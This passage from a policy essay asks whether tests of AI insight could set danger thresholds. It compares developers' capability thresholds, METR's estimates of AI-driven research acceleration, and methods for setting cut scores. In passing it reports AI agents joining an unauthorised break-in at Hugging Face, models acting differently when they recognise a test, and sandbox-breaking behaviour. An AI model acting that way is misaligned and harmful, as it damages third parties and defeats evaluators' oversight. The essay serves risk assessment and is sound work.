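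This is much weaker than the 4.7-fold increase in odds in the study of written virus-recovery plans that CSIS cites. The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing the figures doesn't measure exactly how much is lost between plan and laboratory. But an evaluator who had seen only the written plans would probably have expected a stronger result from the trial.

The trial is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger. Hong and colleagues call for more physical testing as models improve and people become better at using them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who may need help with just one difficult step. And it could understate the help covered by OpenAI's threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline, because the control group had the internet of 2025 and so may have had better tools.

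Proxy tasks can still help rule out a danger. If a model cannot produce a workable plan even with good elicitation, it is unlikely to help a novice carry one out. A high score is mainly a reason to run a test that is closer to the harm. A low score can be reassuring, but only if the proxy tests a step that the attacker needs. Nobody has shown that an attacker needs a model that can rediscover relativity, so a low breakthrough score would not be reassuring in the same way.

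### The thresholds that developers use

The wording of thresholds changes often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to be the latest, although the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it made this statement in August, Astra might already have reached that level.

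Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The table uses the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
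| Weapons made by people with limited skills or resources | Meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, or works as a superhuman research agent | Doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

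The weapons thresholds cover different stages of causing harm. OpenAI's covers a novice creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. A model that helped people make a weapon but not use it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold includes expected harm, which makes it closer to a risk threshold. Someone applying it would have to estimate how often people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do.

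OpenAI and Anthropic both base their thresholds for AI research on acceleration, but they set them at different levels. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up sustained for months, at which point it says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling. Its policy gives an example in which efficiency and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year. Doubling that rate would fit two ordinary years of gains into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9 = 81).

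Crossing Anthropic's threshold triggers measures including extensive logging of the company's own AI development and new security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those on its own. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

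None of the three developers lists insight or creativity as a threshold, though some of their thresholds depend on whether a weapon or attack method is new. The developers also differ on which areas to cover. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

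A developer can also declare that it has crossed a threshold without a test result showing this. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act when it either observes or expects a doubling.

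Anthropic reported in August that progress was accelerating by less than the threshold factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so people had to decide how much confidence to require. According to Zinner, benchmark trends also lag behind the research that produces them, which is a good reason to act on a forecast. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

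### A threshold based on general ability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI suggested something closer to what an advocate of breakthrough scores would want. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, it argued that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they go beyond successive levels of capability, and that perplexity was the most promising basis for setting those levels. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

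perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has an average surprise of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". By that description, it measures something far more general than the ability to help a novice make a weapon.

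OpenAI argues for such a limit on the grounds that a system vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. This argument doesn't depend on a particular attack. It is a serious reason for extra care, and it gives advocates of breakthrough scores a precedent for using a general measure to trigger safeguards, but it isn't evidence that danger starts at any particular perplexity. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and it wants the criteria for passing the first level to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

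The measure also has practical problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its results over time, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

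### Objections and replies

Critics object that developers leave too many assumptions unstated. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold set in advance restrains a company much less if the company chooses the decisive test after seeing the results.

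Defenders can reply that detailed tests soon become obsolete, and that a company committed to last year's test might overlook a new danger. Anthropic now relies on written arguments for safety, which outside experts can review. Such reviews can be useful. METR, for example, concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. But METR could not share everything it saw, because Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts. Outside review is therefore a partial answer, and it works better when reviewers are free to explain their conclusions.

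Another objection is that a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to elicit the capability. Developers respond by treating results as lower bounds on what a model can do, leaving a safety margin, and acting when they can't rule a capability out, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The drawback of this caution is that thresholds become less useful as models improve. Developers will be able to rule out fewer capabilities, and a threshold that every new model might have crossed no longer distinguishes one model from another. Anthropic came close to this position in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report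 for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its assessment, and OpenAI proposes to handle it with better elicitation or more cautious estimates.

Another objection is that capability thresholds can take effect too late. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, but only a model that reaches Critical needs full safeguards during development. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested internally. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every internal run in which a model could use tools.

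OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These measures reduce the reliance on a single test before release, but they take substantial resources. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

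## Whether danger depends on new ideas

Developers set thresholds by working backwards from harms they can describe. None of these thresholds measures insight, so they don't support the third premise, that paradigm-shifting insight makes a specified harm materially easier. The best support for that premise comes from harms that nobody has described yet.

### Harms that are on no list

OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if someone can identify a causal path from it to severe harm, so a harm that nobody has imagined goes untracked, however severe it would be. OpenAI was aware of this problem in 2023, when it included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns" in the test version of its framework.

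Other developers have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores are based on published documents, so a company may do more than it has promised.

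The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for worrying about such risks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

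Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. Nuclear weapons need fissile material that is very hard to produce, so only states have built them. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could release the same energy with simple materials. Governments can't watch everybody, no world authority can reliably restrain states, and some people would use such a weapon even if doing so harmed them greatly. He hypothesizes that unless these conditions change, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

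In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had already listed six abilities that could give an AI system great power, including technology research, hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. A system that excelled at technology research might design weapons or surveillance tools that nobody else had. An advocate of breakthrough scores can combine the two works to argue that a system able to replace the framework of a science would draw balls from the urn faster, and from parts of it that people have not reached.

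A calculation with hypothetical figures shows why speed matters. Suppose one major invention in 1,000 is a black ball. If people make ten major inventions a year, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in a decade is about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If AI raises the rate to 100 a year, the chance is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and governments have no more time than before to prepare.

Nobody knows the proportion of black balls, and the calculation leaves out inventions that protect people. A faster inventor would produce more of those too, and Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. A bigger problem for the advocate is that the danger in Bostrom's example comes from how easy the weapon is to make. Fission was just as new to physicists in the real world, but most people could not make a bomb because the material was hard to obtain. A black ball could also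 be a cheap way of doing something familiar, which would require no new framework.

The argument is a good reason to search for unlisted harms, for instance by having specialists try to misuse a new system without a fixed set of tests. It is a much weaker reason to expect those harms to come from the systems with the highest breakthrough scores.

### Ideas about AI itself

AI research lacks many of the obstacles to turning a new idea into a weapon. A new training method requires only code and computing power, not a pathogen or fissile material, and AI systems can help test it. If the method works, it may improve many dangerous abilities at once, including some that no developer tracks.

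Genewein and colleagues describe how such improvements could compound. They estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. AI systems that found better algorithms could run faster and in greater numbers, which would help them find still better ones.

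In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. With strong enough feedback, each doubling could take less time than the one before. If the first took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, any number of doublings would fit within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24). Real systems usually meet physical limits or other friction long before that, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when automated AI research would meet them.

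Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". The company warns that, without adequate safeguards, AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise it. Autonomous self-improvement is the most plausible case in which insight would be dangerous across many areas at once.

But the insights may not need to be very deep. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also treat a new AI paradigm and recursive improvement as separate paths to superintelligence, although both could happen together. An advocate could reply that the small improvements may run out. Progress might then require a new framework, and a system's capacity for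 insight would matter much more than it does now.

The thresholds for AI research don't require a new framework either. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher threshold includes a fivefold speed-up over the 2024 pace. OpenAI's example is progressing from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

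In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold of doubling the pace of progress. It reasoned that the model was comparable to the earlier Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. These judgements about one model could not show how quickly the company as a whole was progressing.

METR spent 11 weeks on that question. It examined Anthropic's results for released and unreleased models, its computing budgets and its staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident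 that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

Whether this amounts to a doubling caused by AI depends on how one counts. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the total as 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's effect between 1.24 and 2.6 at the same 80% share. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed its threshold already.

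Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

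The public evidence also doesn't show whether a few new ideas or many small ones caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by arguing that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration could give others "a roadmap". His concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check the point that matters most for the third premise.

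McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, a company can double its pace, or come close to it, with systems that mostly assist human researchers. Anyone relying on a low breakthrough score would then have been falsely reassured about the harm that seems most likely to depend on insight.

### Known and novel weapons

Some thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks do mention novelty. The table shows what a model must be able to do to reach each one, and whether it could do so without producing anything new.

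| Threshold | New threats | Known threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-2 (chemical and biological) | Take the place of the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Do not count |
| OpenAI's Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Count if the model can complete the whole process without human help |
| OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies | Do not count |

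Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty". It released Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

The judgement had been close since at least June. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had access to it without safeguards, but judged that it fell short of CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace them.

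People disagree about whether the threshold should allow that gap. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people develop such weapons, and now asks whether it could substitute for scarce human expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the newer question sets a standard that is harder to meet and assumes that a shortage of experts is the only bottleneck. An advantage of the newer question is that evaluators can compare a model's work with that of specialists. But if a lack of money, time or organisation is holding a group back, a model could remove that obstacle and still count as below the threshold.

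Anthropic had teams of specialists attempt research problems with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. According to passages from the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also judged novelty poorly, sometimes treating minor variations on existing work as much newer than they were.

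These results support Anthropic's decision, and thezvi agrees with it. They suggest the model saves experts a lot of reading and calculation but does not yet supply the judgement needed to make a new plan work. They are weaker evidence about what a determined group could do in several months, because the teams had only two working days. Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

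Another problem, raised in a review by the group MCNAIR, is that the public evidence for Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on exercises that people have to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May. These exercises are slow and involve few participants, so a developer can't easily repeat them every time a model improves.

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology refers to a "novel" threat as severe as the agents in the highest category used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. OpenAI believes that spreading the ability to create such a threat could cause millions of deaths, because society would have few safeguards against it. But a model that could complete the whole process for a known, regulated threat on its own would also reach the threshold, even if it contributed no new ideas.

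There is less public evidence about novel biological threats from OpenAI than from Anthropic. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that AI had not yet led to the creation of completely unknown biological threats, and that he was more worried about people replicating what experts already knew (Fortune (2025)). This was an informed opinion about the models of the time, and much stronger models have appeared since.

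Even a novel weapon need not involve a paradigm-shifting insight. If specialists developed a new agent with established methods, it would be new to doctors and the public, but it would not change the questions biologists ask or the terms they use. In Boden's vocabulary, the specialists would have explored a conceptual space without transforming it.

### Unknown flaws and a familiar crime

Cybersecurity shows the same difference between a new threat and a new framework. OpenAI regards attacks that use previously unknown flaws or methods as generally the most serious, because they are "unpredictable and scarce". In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model that the company placed at the Critical level in any area. OpenAI said at the time that the model could find previously unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

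A software flaw that the maintainers don't know about may still be a kind of mistake that programmers have made for decades. Finding one is closer to what Kuhn called puzzle-solving than to a revolution. OpenAI's evaluations could establish that Astra can find such flaws, but not how often attackers would manage to use that skill once the company's safeguards were in place.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is an example of danger without a paradigm shift. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. OpenAI later named the incident as one of two developments that had "underscored the growing risks" of increasingly capable AI. Breaking into computers is a familiar crime that requires no new theory of computer science. Testing only whether the agents could rediscover relativity would not have shown whether they would do this.

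The incident fell far short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. It is good evidence that agents can do real damage by using familiar skills without permission, but it doesn't settle whether those skills are enough to cause a catastrophe. An advocate of breakthrough scores could argue that the worst attacks would still need something new.

Developers can test the relevant skills more directly. Anthropic had Mythos 5.2 look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that had already been published. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). As in the Einstein Test, the model is looking for something people have already found, and it may have read the answers. But every item is a flaw that someone could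 have exploited, so a high score is some evidence about a specific harm.

### Between an idea and its use

A new idea in biology or chemistry can't hurt anyone until people have turned it into something that works. That takes experiments to test the idea, materials, and staff who can handle those materials. A language model can describe skilled laboratory work without giving anyone the skill, which may partly explain why novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained so little from one. An original idea can take longer to test, because nobody has yet shown that it works. Attackers who want a reliable result therefore have a reason to prefer known methods, which fits Heidecke's concern about replication.

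Novelty does give an attacker one great advantage, because defenders have prepared for known threats. Vaccines, detectors and software patches may fail against something their makers did not anticipate. To have this advantage, a threat only has to be new to the defence. A test that rewarded changes to physics would rank general relativity above a small change to a known threat that might defeat a detector but teach scientists nothing. Anyone concerned about attacks would need the opposite ranking, because general relativity defeated no one's defences.

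Most new ideas are of no use to an attacker. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. For one of them, it completed a calculation that physicists had abandoned in 2003 as too laborious, and found that tiny universes of a certain theoretical kind form black holes abruptly as they heat up. The result has no evident use in a weapon, and neither do most of the solutions AI systems have found to open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's safeguards reflect this, since Help Net Security reports that Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research but mentions no such filter for physics.

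People sometimes misjudge which ideas are harmless. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. The first atomic bombs exploded five years later, and number theory became the basis of much modern encryption, which armies rely on. An advocate could say that today's work on black holes might look just as harmless.

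Physicists learned of the danger of nuclear weapons from the discovery of fission at the end of 1938. Within weeks, Leo Szilard and others recognised that the reaction might sustain itself and release enormous energy. They could trace a route from it to a bomb, and they knew to examine next whether anyone could obtain enough suitable uranium. Someone who had rated every physical theory since 1905 for originality would have given relativity and quantum mechanics high scores, but those scores would not have shown that uranium could be used to make a bomb.

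Novelty is therefore worth testing for when evaluators can say what would have to be new and whose defences it would get past. One example is a weapon that existing treatments can't stop, and another is a method that lets AI systems improve their successors without human researchers. A breakthrough score for general insight is much weaker evidence of danger, because it counts these together with harmless discoveries, such as those about black holes. It might still be useful for harms that nobody has listed, since evaluators can't name the relevant area in advance. Even then, it would have to be better than a measure of general ability at helping to predict which systems can find such harms.

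## What a threshold for dangerous insight would have to show

A developer who wanted to restrict every model above a certain breakthrough score would need evidence for all four premises. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers who rely on evaluations publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one, and that outside experts review the justifications. Researchers can test each premise in one or more studies and say beforehand which result would count against it.

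### Studies that could fail

The first premise needs a definition of insight that examiners fix before anyone sees the results. To test the definition, a developer could give two panels of scientists and historians the same 100 cases, some of them historical discoveries and some of them answers from models, and have each panel classify them separately. A common measure of agreement is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

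If the panels disagree on 15 cases and would have disagreed on 50 by chance, alpha is 0.70. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory capability evaluations, and criticises AI researchers for relying on a behavioural science scale on which anything above 0.41 counts as "moderate". A test that could hold back a model should presumably meet a higher standard than an exploratory one. If the panels kept disagreeing on cases such as the periodic table, the definition would not be ready for use.

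Researchers would also have to show that scores on two kinds of breakthrough test still correlate after controlling for general ability. If no correlation remains, the claim that the tests measure insight fails. Researchers would need about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.6, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, so a study of the leading systems could detect only a strong correlation.

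The verdict should also stay the same when the harness, the judge or the model family marking the answers changes. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend asking what proportion of test-takers would get the same classification from another version of the test or another marker. They note that a test is no better than a coin flip if it classifies people consistently only half the time. The comparison has to be stricter when the verdict is rare, because two versions of a test that each flagged 10% of models at random would still agree on 82% of models (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), mostly because both cleared the same ones. Researchers should check how often both versions flag the same models.

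A sensible rule is to choose the strongest available harness before the test, since a weaker one can hide real ability. The rule should also require stable verdicts across judges, because a score can't support a threshold if replacing one competent judge with another often changes which models are above it.

Two models with the same score may also have different abilities. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, observes that most AI evaluations average the correct answers, as if every question were equally informative. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark illusion*, show that models with similar accuracy can disagree about many of the same questions. Two models that each rediscover three breakthroughs out of ten may have found different ones, and perhaps only one of those discoveries involved a skill an attacker could use.

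Researchers could test the second premise by comparing high and low scorers of similar general ability on open problems. OpenAI's list of 4,000 could supply the mathematics problems, but the study would also need problems from fields such as biology, where someone has to run experiments. Specialists who did not know the scores would decide which discoveries were valid and whether any replaced a framework. The premise would fail if the high scorers discovered no more than the low scorers. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts yet, and may have few generations of models left to build one before models become dangerous.

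Testing the third premise requires a named threat model and a step in it that currently stops people. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) advises evaluators to concentrate on abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. AI research is probably the best place to start, because the test can closely resemble the real step. Researchers could take models with similar general ability but different breakthrough scores and ask each to devise a training method that beats the best existing one with the same computing power. If the high scorers did clearly better, that would support the premise for this threat model. The premise would fail there if they did no better, or if their gains came from small adjustments that low scorers could make just as well.

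A study of biological weapons would need human participants as well as models. Suppose that 5% of novices completed a safe laboratory task with help from a low-scoring model and 15% completed it with help from a high-scoring one (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest of its kind, had 153 participants in total.

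Even if breakthrough scores had a well-established link to harm, a low score would be reassuring only if every way of causing that harm required insight. According to Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, attackers can usually carry out a given threat with any of several combinations of abilities, and a model poses the risk if it has all the abilities in at least one of them. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that, in cybersecurity at least, some combinations do not require insight.

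### How examiners set a cut score

The fourth premise requires a justified cut score. Gekker and colleagues say that a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat model, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds it. They want people to settle disagreements about the threshold while designing the evaluation, because disputes that start after the results arrive do more damage.

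Schools and licensing bodies have long experience of setting cut scores. Zieky and Perie, writing for the testing organisation ETS, say there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel could discover. People decide how good is good enough, then use a method for setting cut scores to turn that decision into a number.

In the Angoff method, judges estimate how likely a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass, would be to answer each test question correctly. Each judge's cut score is the average of their estimates, so a judge who gives 90%, 70%, 60% and 40% on a four-question test has a cut score of 65%. The panel's cut score is the average over all the judges.

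In the borderline-group method, examiners score real candidates on a checklist and separately judge whether each candidate's whole performance was a pass, a fail or borderline. The cut score is the average checklist score of the borderline candidates.

The choice of method can matter more than the candidates' ability. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) applied the Angoff and borderline-group methods to a test in which physical therapy students help a patient move in bed. The Angoff method gave a cut score of 67.8%, and the borderline-group method gave 86.1%. In an earlier class of 92 students, 91 would have passed with the first score and only 56 with the second.

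Part of the explanation may be that the examiners who rated whole performances cared mostly about safety. Students' scores on 14 items essential to patient safety predicted whether the examiners passed them, but their total scores had no statistically significant effect. Tappan and colleagues therefore preferred a method with separate cut scores for the safety items and the other items, so that a student could not make up for a dangerous mistake with good paperwork.

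A total breakthrough score could also hide the lack of a necessary skill. An attacker usually has to complete every step of a threat model, so a high score for insight should not make up for an AI system's inability to troubleshoot an experiment, unless the attacker can already do that. A threshold for danger would probably have to be a set of minimum scores for a specified actor, and insight would be at most one of them.

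### When no known case lies above the line

Both methods depend on experience with people near the cutoff. Teachers have met many borderline students, but *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that assessors may still have very different ideas of what a borderline candidate is. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls the probabilities in the Angoff method practically impossible to estimate.

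Judges of a breakthrough test would be in a much worse position. The Angoff method would require them to estimate the probability that a model with barely enough insight to be dangerous would rediscover relativity. None of them has seen such a model, so their estimates would mostly reflect their opinions about AI. Zieky and Perie advise checking judges' estimates against the performance of real test-takers and being prepared to choose the cut score another way if the two don't match. Nobody could make that check here. The borderline-group method would be impossible to use because it averages the scores of real borderline cases.

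Judges also rely on their sense of what is possible. Zieky and Perie remark that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. Beliefs about what AI can do go out of date much faster than beliefs about how fast children can run. On ARC-AGI-3, leading results rose from 0.37% to 62.7% within months.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because OpenAI has declared that GPT-6 Astra crossed its Critical threshold, so researchers could check whether breakthrough scores would have singled Astra out. EurekaBench scores would not have. Astra came third for insight, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so a cut score low enough to flag Astra would have flagged those two as well. It is unclear whether flagging them would have been a false alarm, since OpenAI's threshold does not apply to Anthropic's models. One known example is also far too few to set a cut score.

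A developer could also extrapolate from models below the threshold by measuring how much they help with a step in the threat model, fitting a curve, and finding the score at which the help would become unacceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a score of 20 raises an attacker's chance of completing the step by 2 percentage points and a model with a score of 40 raises it by 4 points. If the relationship is a straight line, the rise will reach 8 points at a score of 80. If the help doubles with every 20 points of score, it will reach 8 points at a score of 60. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. Only testing a model with a score well above 40 could show which is right, and that model might already be dangerous.

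Irregular's method for turning results into a level of capability has evaluators group tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success rate at each level, and find the level at which success falls to a rate they chose in advance, such as 10%. A low rate makes sense when an attacker can try many times and recognise a success. The method suits computer break-ins, because specialists can grade their difficulty, but it would be hard to apply to breakthroughs. Irregular treats which level is dangerous as a separate question that only threat modelling can answer.

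### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a developer has found a cut score despite these difficulties, and 5% of models have truly crossed the line. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the models that have crossed, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of the models that have not. The table shows the results for 1,000 models if 5% have crossed and if 20% have. All the figures are invented.

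| | 5% have crossed | 20% have crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed and flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Crossed but cleared | 10 | 40 |
| Not crossed but flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Not crossed and cleared | 855 | 720 |
| Share of flagged models that have crossed | 30% | 67% |
| Share of cleared models that have crossed | 1.2% | 5.3% |

If 5% of models are dangerous, most flags are false alarms even though the test is fairly accurate, because there are far more safe models than dangerous ones. If 20% are dangerous, a flag is more than twice as likely to be right, but a cleared model is more than four times as likely to be dangerous. More models will presumably become dangerous as AI improves, so a developer who kept quoting last year's figure would understate the chance that a cleared model is dangerous.

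Whether a 30% chance of danger justifies a restriction depends on how bad it is to restrict a safe system compared with leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Zieky and Perie give the example of a pilot's licence, where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. The comparison is much less clear in most schools, and Zieky and Perie regard it as a question of values that evidence cannot settle.

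In the 5% case, the developer can work out when the test would change a decision. Restricting all the flagged models would stop 40 dangerous models but also restrict 95 harmless ones. If restriction prevented all of the harm, this would be worthwhile as long as missing a dangerous model was more than about 2.4 times as bad as restricting a harmless one (95/40). Restricting the cleared models as well would stop 10 more dangerous models but restrict 855 more harmless ones, which would be worthwhile only if a miss was more than 85.5 times as bad (855/10).

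The test is therefore useful only if the ratio of the two costs is between about 2.4 and 85.5. Whatever the scores, the developer should release every model if the ratio is below that range and restrict every model if it is above. If the harm is an attack that could kill thousands of people, many regulators would put the ratio far above 85.5, so a low score on this test would not justify releasing a model. They would need a test with far fewer misses, or safeguards that did not depend on the score.

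### What twenty known cases would prove

To establish that a test has a sensitivity of 80%, researchers would have to try it on models that they already knew to be over the line. Suppose they had 20 such models and the test flagged all of them. If the test's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in 20 independent cases is (1 − *m*)²⁰. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

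*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a test that caught all 20 known cases could still miss about one dangerous model in seven. To lower the highest plausible miss rate to 5%, researchers would need 59 cases without a miss, and to lower it to 1% they would need 299. No developer has even 20 models that it knows to be dangerous because of their insight. Twenty versions of one model wouldn't be enough, because a test that caught one of them would probably catch them all.

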